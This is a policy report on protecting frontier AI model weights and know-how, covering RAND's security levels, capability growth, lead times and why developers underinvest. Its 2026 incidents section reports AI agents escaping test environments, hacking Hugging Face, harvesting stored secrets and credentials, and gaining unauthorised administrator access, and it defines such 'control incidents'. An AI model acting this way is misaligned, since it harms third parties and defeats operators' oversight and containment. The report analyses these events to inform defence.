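# Keeping Security Investment in Step with Frontier AI Capabilities: Shared Industry-Government Programmes

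## What AI developers have to protect and how security is graded

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. They need the same defences as any technology company, but they also have to protect the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which cost a fortune to compute and which anyone with a copy can use. Criminals and states both have reason to want these files. Strong protections for them can take years to build, while the next, more capable model may be only months away. People disagree about how far security has fallen behind capabilities and who should pay to close the gap, but they share a vocabulary that comes mostly from one 2024 study.

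### The assets

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, singled them out because they concentrate in one place everything expensive that went into the model. The training costs it quoted, $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, belong to models that newer ones have long since overtaken, but the asymmetry remains. A thief pays none of it. He needs the model's architecture, which he can perhaps infer from the weights, and computing power to run the copy, which RAND put at under half a cent for a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. He can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained in, as Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, pointed out. And nobody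 can recall a copy. By 2024 at least one of the most capable models of its time, arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. (Where a developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, guarding particular copies serves no purpose.)

Developers also have to protect unreleased models, whose weights sit on the company's machines while researchers are still testing them and adding safeguards. RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, service to customers over the internet, and installation on another organisation's premises. A model can pass through the first three before the public hears of it. The data, code and computing clusters used for training need protection as well. The US National Security Agency (NSA) counts these too. *Super Intelligence Security Center*, a page on the agency's unit for this work, defines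 the field as protecting training data, models, abilities and life cycles from digital attacks, theft and damage.

Algorithmic insights are the know-how for training a model, held in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the study of weights, also includes new architectures and ways of preparing data, techniques that improve a model after its main training, and methods for running it more cheaply. It cites an estimate that such advances halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, nearly a threefold gain each year.

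### Theft, sabotage and agents that leave their limits

Digital theft leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice it. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public, so a count of publicly known breaches will understate the danger.

Sabotage, or tampering, damages a model or the data and systems that produce it. Thiergart argues that a close race between American and Chinese developers raises the reward for sabotage, especially once AI systems do much of the research on their successors and a delay of weeks or months might decide the outcome. She is responding to the common objection that there is little reason to guard American models so closely if Chinese developers have nearly caught up. At first, covert tampering might only make a model underperform and waste its developer's resources.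 Her argument depends heavily on a forecast about automated research, and she cites no case of such sabotage at a developer.

The remaining kind of failure can happen without an attacker. AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of actions, often with little supervision, can step outside the limits their operator set, as incidents at several developers showed in 2026. That October, the American standards institute (NIST), the NSA and the country's civilian cyber-defence agency (CISA) officially defined such events as control incidents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). In a control incident, agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act.

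The National Law Review distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target. In a control incident, an agent might contact outsiders or move money without authorisation. The definition excludes events in which an outsider has hijacked the agent with planted instructions or someone has built a backdoor into the model, because the agent is then acting for someone. A security team watching an agent misbehave may not know for some time whether the event meets the definition, and has to stop the agent in either case.

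These failures also overlap. One of the channels that worry the three agencies is an agent copying model weights, which would amount to theft without a human thief. Thiergart therefore wants developers to treat their own models as a new type of insider, and acknowledges that containment can only delay a system far more capable than people.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

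RAND built its scale from interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and frontier developers. It first sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) according to their people, time, money and existing access. It then compiled 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine families. Four families concern software and access rights: unauthorised code, compromised credentials, attacks on the access-control system, and ways to bypass it. The other five cover weaknesses specific to AI systems, access to closed networks and data, physical intrusion, suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of staff. The vast majority of the 38 have already occurred in the real world.

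The experts next rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker against an average technology company. Those ratings largely determined which security level a protection belongs to, because each level has to include a defence against any vector that scores above 1 for the matching class. Eight vectors were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but within reach of OC4 or OC5, so a company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against those vectors.

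The table shows the security levels, each of which includes all the protections of the levels below it. Its descriptions of attackers' resources follow the definitions reprinted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Upper bound on the attacker's resources | Typical protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor authentication; a log of who had access |
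| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Staff access to weights only through a restricted interface; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which shields weights while in use |
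| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, state resources | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

The levels are not evenly spaced. The attacker's budget grows a millionfold from OC1 to OC5, and the two largest jumps, a hundredfold each, are from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. The benchmarks require two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Systems at the first four levels are defined as ones that "can likely thwart" the attackers in question, while an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 not yet possible and expected that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Some of the measures could take years of work. In this field, "lead time" means the delay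 between deciding on a protection and having it work.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed about fundamentals at the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures sufficient against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Saying that a company "is at SL4" is therefore a judgement about a bundle of measures, and competent people may dispute it. Averaging across the measures is also misleading, because strength against one family of attack does not make up for a gap in another. RAND offered the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and the later SL5 Standard is an attempt to narrow that gap for the top level. The levels also do not specify which one a given model requires.

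A more important limit for this report is that the scale grades only protection against the theft or copying of weights. It does not cover sabotage and was not designed for control incidents. Many of the same measures help with these, including isolated networks, tight permissions and monitoring, but a developer could satisfy SL3 and still have poor control over its own agents. The attacker classes also fit such agents badly. OC3 assumes an insider with generous access and modest resources, and an agent with an employee's access and the output of a large team would not fit any of the classes.

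### Why know-how is harder to protect than weights

A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so transferring them is easy to notice. Most people who use the model never need to read the weights file, so a developer can keep it on a few guarded machines. Know-how is harder to protect because it is scattered through source code, design documents, messages and people's memories, and a valuable piece of it may be a few lines long. Experts at the workshop behind the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observed that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could leak in a casual conversation at a party. They saw no strong link between an insight's value and how easily a company can defend it.

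Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for insights. Most carry over from the list for weights, and the six new ones mainly concern what people say, show on a screen or know when they leave for another employer. The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means that each person learns only what the job requires. The five security levels for insights mirror those for weights. Compartmentalisation is an informal habit at the second level, the third introduces formal compartments, and the fourth separates them cryptographically. At the fifth, nobody can belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and researchers might have to live on site.

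Such rules hinder research, which advances by combining ideas across teams. Thiergart thinks that compartments as strict as those usual in American government programmes would reduce developers' productivity prohibitively. The workshop's experts disagreed mainly about how to weigh security against productivity. Neither side denied that strong measures are needed or that they reduce productivity.

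A thief can also use stolen weights immediately, whereas a stolen insight is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. That person can, however, keep applying it to every later model. Some insights lose their value within weeks because others discover them independently, and spreading some insights widely may do more good than harm. A developer might therefore reasonably aim to protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for that combination and take no position on which insights deserve secrecy.

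### The public bodies

Two of the American bodies changed their names in autumn 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order applies the new term to the same technologies that federal law already defined as AI. "SI" in an American document from this period therefore does not imply machines that surpass people.

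CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It tests models, helps to develop voluntary standards and acts as industry's main point of contact in government. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, though its primary role stayed largely the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre also lacked a permanent head, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. With that budget, the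 centre can test models and convene companies, but it could not pay for much construction.

The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, formerly the AI Security Center, can draw on the agency's intelligence about foreign attackers. The Department of War describes it as the NSA's focal point for best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks. Its remit centres on national security systems and the defence industry, so commercial developers deal with it mostly as a partner. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which kept its name, is the civilian agency that helps defend networks and critical infrastructure and receives the cybersecurity incident reports that the law requires. Under the voluntary October 2026 practices, developers would share details of control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA's centre.

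In Britain the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models and researches their risks for the government, which makes it CAISSI's nearest counterpart. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on their defences and helps them respond to serious attacks.

### Acting together and acting alone

A shared programme is a standing arrangement in which developers and government jointly fund, build, test or require security measures. The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, partly fits this description. In May 2025 it was a group of about 40 people from across the industry that aimed to give American developers the option of deploying SL5 within three years. Under this approach, called "optionality", engineers develop and test a protection in advance so that a developer can switch it on quickly without bearing its full cost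 in the meantime.

A unilateral slowdown is a delay that one developer accepts to improve its security while its rivals carry on. The developer becomes more secure but may lose customers to those rivals.

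## How far security trails capability growth

Whether a developer needs to accept such a delay depends on how far its defences have fallen behind its models, and nobody can measure that gap directly. Researchers express capability in hours of human work or in points on an index. For security there are only RAND's five levels, and outsiders cannot verify which one a company has reached. Researchers can still compare the two by estimating how much models improve in the months it takes to build a protection.

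### How fast capability is growing

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, estimates each model's task horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By March 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

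The doubling time depends on the period measured. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gave a long-run figure of roughly seven months, while METR's January 2026 table implies only 89 days for the period since 2024. Later estimates fall in between. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found 4.2 months for the horizon at 80% success, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives about four months. Four months is a reasonable central figure and seven a cautious one. The horizons themselves are rough estimates. GPT-5's was around two hours when AI Frontiers wrote about it, but 214 minutes on METR's later set of tasks, and in March 2026 a correction to METR's method cut recent values by up to 20%. Because the horizons double so quickly, such revisions move a projected date by weeks or a few months.

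Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. The top score rose from 150 with GPT-5 to 167 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so growth on the index has been fast and fairly steady, with no clear new acceleration in 2026. A one-point rise does not correspond to a fixed increase in danger.

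AISI's cyber tasks are more directly relevant to security because they test skills an intruder would need. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved one of the institute's complex cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In September AISI reported on tests of a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment through their suppliers in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

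People disagree about whether such results are surprising. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and he argued that cyber capabilities were following a long-standing trend. He pointed to software flaws that AI agents had found on their own: one in a widely used database in 2024, 15 in a Berkeley study in spring 2025, and about 20 reported by Google that summer. On AISI's own tasks, however, 2026 models have exceeded the earlier trend. Even if Meserole is right, that is uncomfortable for developers, because they had nearly two years' warning.

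Measurement is also becoming harder. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, outside testers said they got days instead of weeks with some models before release, often through a single connection shared with other testers. Models increasingly detect that they are being tested. Published scores also leave out unreleased models, which stay internal for months, according to AI Frontiers.

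### What developers promise and where they stand

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers' published policies, eleven of which cover the protection of model weights. Google DeepMind's policy comes closest to using RAND's scale. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, and SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI progress. It recommends SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, but adds that the whole field must adopt that level together.

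Other policies are harder to place on the scale. The Anthropic policy that METR examined, which the company has since replaced, aimed to stop most attempts by criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programmes using untargeted techniques, which is roughly SL3. OpenAI listed practices, such as access management and auditing, without naming a level. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", which gives the company wide discretion.

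Some of these thresholds may be close. According to *AI #193*, by the commentator thezvi, Anthropic warns in its amended share prospectus that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Google DeepMind words its threshold differently, but under its scheme a developer in that position would need about SL3, and SL4 if automation went further.

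These policies set out what future models will require, but developers seldom publish what security they already have. One exception is Google's Gemini 2.5, a 2025 model whose documentation, as quoted by AI Frontiers, describes it as aligned with SL2. For other models there are only outside estimates. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) offered an "informed guess" in February 2024 that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. He had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the misuse of AI. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most were just finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3. She thought a few advanced ones might be starting on SL4, while some remained much lower.

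Both speakers know the industry well, so their agreement is some evidence. But neither published a method or a company-by-company assessment, and the two estimates are hardly independent, because both speakers campaign for stronger security and rely on the same RAND study. The estimates are also old. In the 15 months between them, task horizons doubled about twice even at the slower rate, while the estimated security level moved by perhaps half a step, but the estimates are too coarse to establish a trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded, similarly but more vaguely, that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers.

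Developers accept that they face such attackers. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned investors about state-sponsored hackers, insiders, job applicants using false identities, and outsiders pressuring its staff. Companies about to sell shares commonly list every risk they can think of, so the warning does not show how likely Anthropic considers any of these. Still, SL3 to SL5 are supposed to stop all these kinds of attack.

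### Staff and money

Most information about security staff comes from passing remarks. Ladish recalled that in 2022 he and one colleague, both part-time, were Anthropic's entire security team. By February 2024 the team had grown to a few dozen people and was due to double soon. Anthropic was also growing quickly, so these numbers do not show whether security's share of staff rose.

There is no audited public series of any frontier developer's security spending. Stock-market listings will produce more accounts, beginning with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, but these may not show security spending separately, because a company can spread it across research, computing and administration. A useful series would first need a definition of security spending. An isolated data centre, for example, is both a security measure and a place to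 train models, so two developers could count the same building differently.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic spends $10 million in about five hours. Meserole told Congress that the Frontier Model Forum had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations in nearly three years. The comparison leaves out each member's own security budget, which is presumably far larger, but it shows how little the companies have spent together on the problem.

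At the other extreme, Ladish guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget. A third of Anthropic's operating costs for the first half of 2026 would be about $5.7 billion. He did not claim much precision for his estimate, which he made when AI developers were much smaller. The cost of guards, secure buildings and redesigned software would not rise each time a company doubled its sales, so the true share has probably fallen.

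### The lead-time calculation

A company can tighten some permissions quickly, but securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years, as Bengio and colleagues note. Estimates for SL5, the highest level, vary. The SL5 Task Force set a three-year target, but Thiergart thought the work needed to happen in one or two years and that the field was already about three years late. Ladish understood from RAND's early work that some of the research might take as long as five years, and said he would love someone to prove that wrong. Two to three years is therefore a plausible lead time for a serious programme aimed at SL4 or SL5.

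If L is the lead time and D is the doubling time of task horizons, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(L/D) while the work is under way. A programme of two to three years spans six to nine doublings if each takes four months, so horizons grow by a factor of 64 to 512. If each doubling takes seven months, the factor is about 11 to 35. The table adds other lead times and METR's fastest estimate.

| Lead time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
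|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 8 | 17 |
| 2 years | 11 | 64 | about 300 |
| 3 years | 35 | 512 | about 5,000 |
| 5 years | 380 | about 33,000 | about 1.5 million |

Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, growth by a factor of 64 would let models complete tasks that take a person half a working year, and a factor of 512 would extend that to about four years. With seven-month doublings, the same programme would end with models handling one to three and a half months of work. The bottom row is not a forecast, since it assumes that exponential growth continues for five years without shortages of money, electricity or suitable data. The calculation is most useful for showing how much the result depends on the doubling time. Shortening it from seven months to four multiplies the result of a three-year programme by about 15.

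It also exposes a weakness in policies that require protections only once a capability appears. Magic, a small developer of coding models, promised stronger protections "if and when" it saw evidence that its models were proficient in dangerous areas. If a protection takes two years to build, a company that waits for such evidence must either operate without the protection or pause its work for those two years. Suppose a developer wants a two-year measure ready by the time models can do a month of human work, about 160 hours. If the length of task that models can do doubles every four months, the developer has to start when they can do two and a half hours of work, which was around GPT-5's level in August 2025. OpenAI's policy partly addresses this problem by covering models that OpenAI forecasts will reach its highest threshold, as well as those that already have.

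A task horizon 64 times longer does not make a model 64 times more dangerous. The horizon is how long a person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time, and it does not measure how much harm those tasks could do. A thief who must get 20 steps right in someone else's network needs a more reliable model than that. Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, when the longest horizons at 50% success were several hours. METR's tasks are also tidier than work in a real company's systems, because each has a clear goal and a way to tell whether the model has achieved it.

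The danger from AI models probably rises in steps as they become more capable. A model that can carry out most of an intrusion but always fails at the last stage may add little to what a criminal can already do, while a slightly better one could complete the intrusion. Assuming that danger grows in proportion to capability could therefore overstate the change in one year and understate it in the next.

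Defences do not need to grow 64-fold either. A system that can keep out the most capable attackers does not need replacing just because what it protects has become more valuable, although more of those attackers will try. But attackers can use AI too, and agents let each of RAND's attacker classes do more with the same people, time and money. According to Meserole, groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used agents at every stage of an attack, and unskilled criminals now sell ransomware that AI wrote for them. One testing company told Axios that an unpublished software flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000. A frontier developer replied that its model could find new ones. If such flaws become cheap, a company that keeps the same defences will fall to a lower level on the scale.

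AI may also shorten the lead time. Meserole described models that find flaws, write repairs and help engineers write safer code from the start. thezvi reports that Cisco, the network equipment maker, plans to have two people rewrite 98% of its old code within two years. If agents speed up defensive software work as much as they speed up everything else, a fixed L overstates the lead time for that part of the programme. A fixed L is still reasonable for buildings, chips with new security features and staff vetting.

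### The incidents of 2026

Agents that left their test environments caused the year's best-known failures. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026). The target was Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers, according to *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets.

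Anthropic disclosed similar failures in its prospectus. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes four models that reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner. The partner had instructions to disable internet access, but an error left the test environment connected. One early model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to someone else's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with one another.

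Outsiders have also gained access to AI companies' systems. Security testers reached Anthropic's internal Slack, a messaging service where colleagues share much of a company's know-how, by exploiting flaws in other companies' products, according to thezvi's *AI #192*. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers but does not develop frontier models, suffered two breaches in October. In the first, intruders used the company's internal credentials to enter customer accounts. The second, through a cloud provider that housed its servers, exposed tens of thousands of files, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026).

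A larger security budget would have helped with some of these failures more than others. The open internet connection in Anthropic's tests was a misconfiguration. Someone had already chosen the right setting, and checking it before the test began would have cost almost nothing. More money would have made a bigger difference to monitoring and isolation. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours, long enough for a well-staffed monitoring team to notice and stop them. A more expensive design would also have had no physical route to the internet, so one wrong setting could not have connected it.

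The Slack and Fireworks intrusions partly involved suppliers, a risk that a single company's spending does less to reduce. Stolen credentials are a more ordinary problem with known remedies. A developer can inspect its suppliers or replace their products with its own, but both are slow, and thezvi thinks developers still use Slack because nobody has had time to work out something better. Even a project with a very large budget can be breached through its suppliers. Ladish recalled that Chinese hackers stole designs for the American F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone cost more than $50 billion, by starting with less secure contractors.

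Containing a capable agent is the least settled problem. OpenAI could have followed normal good practice and kept fewer secrets within reach of its test systems. But Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that even with tighter isolation and better monitoring, it is hard to build a secure box around something much smarter than its builders. More money can fund research on this, but it can't guarantee a working answer by a given date.

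These incidents are better evidence about control than about theft. They show that developers ran highly capable agents in environments that could not contain them, and that agents found passwords and secrets that people had left accessible. The incidents do not establish a company's level on RAND's scale, and counting them could mislead because developers have begun to look harder for incidents and disclose more of them.

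### Evidence that the gap may be smaller

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights. This counts against the view that companies at SL2 or SL3 are easy targets for states. It also seems to conflict with the leaks RAND had counted by 2024, unless leaks by people with access are treated separately from theft by intruders. The nearest later case is the first Fireworks breach, in which attackers reached some customers' datasets and partly built models. UNN's account does not mention a frontier model or a completed copy of anyone's weights.

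The absence of known thefts could mean that existing defences work or that nobody has tried hard enough. States may also have stolen models without the thefts becoming public. RAND's experts described the secrecy of state operations, and Ladish pointed to leaked American intelligence records, most of whose targets had never been made public. The absence of known thefts is better evidence that criminals have not stolen a model, because they would often want to sell it or demand a ransom for it.

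Rivals may also have an easier way to copy capabilities. In adversarial distillation, they collect a model's answers in bulk and train their own model on them. OpenAI disrupted one such campaign, which began in July 2026, and linked its core to people associated with the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China's Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got the model to decrypt it in another, without breaking into a database. If distillation works well enough, rivals have less reason to steal a model's weights, and even perfect protection of the weights would not stop them from copying its capabilities this way.

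Security efforts have also grown. Anthropic's security team has expanded far beyond its two part-time founders, and the Frontier Model Forum's members now exchange information about threats. After the test failures, Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training. NDTV also reports that the company delayed the initial training of a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of weights and intellectual property. The delay shows that security can now hold up a developer's most valuable project, and it suggests that Anthropic judged its existing protections inadequate for the new model.

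## Why a developer acting alone spends too little on security

Anthropic's delay also shows that a developer will pay for security without anyone forcing it to, at least when its own property is at risk. But it may still pay too little. Earlier economic research on other kinds of company suggests two main reasons for a shortfall. Part of the harm from a breach falls on people other than the company breached, which economists call an externality. And a company that pays for better protection may lose ground to rivals that do not.

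### What a company would choose to spend

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives the standard account of how much a company should spend to protect a given set of information. A breach costs the company L (now a sum of money, no longer a lead time). Spending an additional z on security lowers the chance of a breach from v to S, and each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. To minimise the total of its spending and expected loss, z + S × L, the company should stop when one more dollar of security saves exactly one dollar of expected loss.

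A simple version of their model uses S = v/(az + 1), where a measures how much protection a dollar buys. One more dollar then saves vaL/(az + 1)². Setting this equal to 1 and solving for z gives the best amount to spend:

z* = (√(vaL) − 1)/a

If vaL is 1 or less, the company should spend nothing extra.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer has a 20% chance of having its best model stolen, and that the theft would cost it $50 billion in future business. Let a be 0.01 per $1 million, so that the first $100 million of spending halves the risk, the next halving takes $200 million and the one after that $400 million. Then vaL is 0.2 × 0.01 × 50,000 = 100, its square root is 10, and the company should spend $900 million, which cuts the risk to 2%. Beyond that point, each additional dollar would save the company less than a dollar.

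In this example the developer spends 9% of its original expected loss of $10 billion. Gordon and Loeb found that, for two broad classes of breach function, the best amount to spend never exceeds vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss. For the simple formula above, the limit is 25%. Baryshnikov and Lelarge later showed independently that the 37% limit holds for every log-convex breach function, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022). Log-convex means, roughly, that each extra dollar removes no larger a fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

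Protections at the top of RAND's scale may not meet that condition. Isolating a data centre does little to stop a determined state until the builders remove the last outside connection, so most of the benefit comes from the final part of the spending. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, acknowledge that other researchers have constructed cases in which the 37% rule fails. For example, if an indivisible measure costs 60% of the expected loss and removes the whole risk, the company should buy it. The rule is therefore unsuitable as a cap on an SL5 budget.

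Another of Gordon and Loeb's results may matter more for frontier developers. Under some plausible assumptions, the best amount to spend on security rises with vulnerability at first and then falls, because very vulnerable information can cost too much to protect. A top-priority operation by a leading state might succeed against almost any company today. Considering only its own finances, a developer could reasonably defend itself well against criminals, accept that it can't stop the state, and stop improving its security somewhere around SL3.

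### Losses that fall on other people

The company's L includes only its own losses, but whoever steals a model can use it against other people. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues point out that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that restrain a developer. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives the example of a foreign adversary that plants a backdoor in an American model for use in a war. The developer's profits stay the same as long as there is peace, which may last for years.

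In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with Lucyshyn and Zhou, extended the model to such cases. They replaced the private loss L with the sum of private and outside losses, so the ceiling on spending becomes 37% of everyone's expected loss. Suppose the theft in the example would cost outsiders $400 billion on top of the developer's $50 billion. Now vaL is 900 and its square root is 30. The right amount to spend is $2.9 billion, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

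| Spending | Risk of theft | Developer's expected loss | Everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 20% | $10 billion | $90 billion |
| $900 million | 2% | $1 billion | $9 billion |
| $2.9 billion | 0.67% | $0.33 billion | $3 billion |

Going from the second row to the third costs $2 billion and saves $6 billion, but only $0.67 billion of the saving goes to the developer. If the developer paid the full cost, it would be about $1.3 billion worse off, and its shareholders would have good reason to object.

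The total loss is nine times the developer's private loss, but the right spending is only about three times as high because the formula uses the square root of the loss. This makes the budget less sensitive to guesses about harm, which helps because nobody can estimate the harm well. If the total loss from the theft were $200 billion instead of $450 billion, the right amount would be $1.9 billion.

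These figures show the direction of the error better than its size. Gordon and Loeb wrote that they did not intend the model for national assets or catastrophic losses. They assumed a company that cares only about average outcomes, but people facing a catastrophe usually want to pay more than the average loss to avoid it, which would widen the gap.

They also held the threat constant. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) drops that assumption by letting attacks arrive in bursts, and *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) lets the attacker respond to what the defender does. In the second model, both sides invest in AI, and the attacker's AI partly erodes the defender's. The attacker has more reason to invest when the defender deploys more, because there is more to erode. Some of the $2 billion would then buy less protection than the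 table suggests.

Some security measures harm other companies by diverting attacks to them. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extended the model to cover such attacks. If a developer's stronger defences only send the thief to a rival, the developer benefits but the public gains nothing, and companies could even spend too much on these defences. Hidden defences, by contrast, help others. A car thief who cannot tell which cars carry a tracking device has to worry about all of them, so each owner who installs one also protects other owners.

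A developer might try to recover the cost of security from its customers, who also suffer if someone tampers with a model they rely on. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analysed a similar problem using a formula of the same shape as Gordon and Loeb's. A company that supplies a model to other businesses negotiates a fee with each of them. The fee captures only part of what the company's investment in safety is worth to them, so the company may invest too little. The paper covers everyday failures, such as toxic answers or bad advice, but not catastrophes. The problem is probably worse for protection against theft, because customers can notice bad advice but cannot check how well a developer guards its weights.

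A company can also misjudge its own risk. Bengio and colleagues note that governments have classified intelligence about attackers that developers do not see. Suppose the developer in the example believes its risk is 5% when it is really 20%. It will spend $400 million and think it has reduced the risk to 1%, when it is really 4%. This error is not an externality, and the government could correct it without a subsidy, just by sharing what it knows.

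### Depending on other companies' care

So far the developer's risk has depended only on its own spending. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, studied cases in which a party's risk also depends on what others do. Their main example is two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage. Each can screen the bags it checks in, but has no time to screen bags transferred from the other. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was checked in at Malta and passed through Frankfurt and London without inspection.

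In an example with two airlines, a bomb costs an airline 1,000 units and screening costs 185. An airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of losing a plane to a bomb in one of its own bags. If the other airline does not screen, transferred bags add a further 10% chance of a bomb.

If the other airline screens, screening saves an airline 200, more than the 185 it costs. If the other does not, a transferred bag may destroy the plane anyway, so screening saves only 180 and is not worth the money. As a result, either both airlines screen or neither does. Both airlines prefer that both screen, because each then pays 185 instead of expecting to lose 280, but neither wants to start alone.

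If screening costs between 200 and 280, each airline prefers not to screen even when the other does, though both would be better off if both screened. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so assuring each airline that the other will screen does not solve it.

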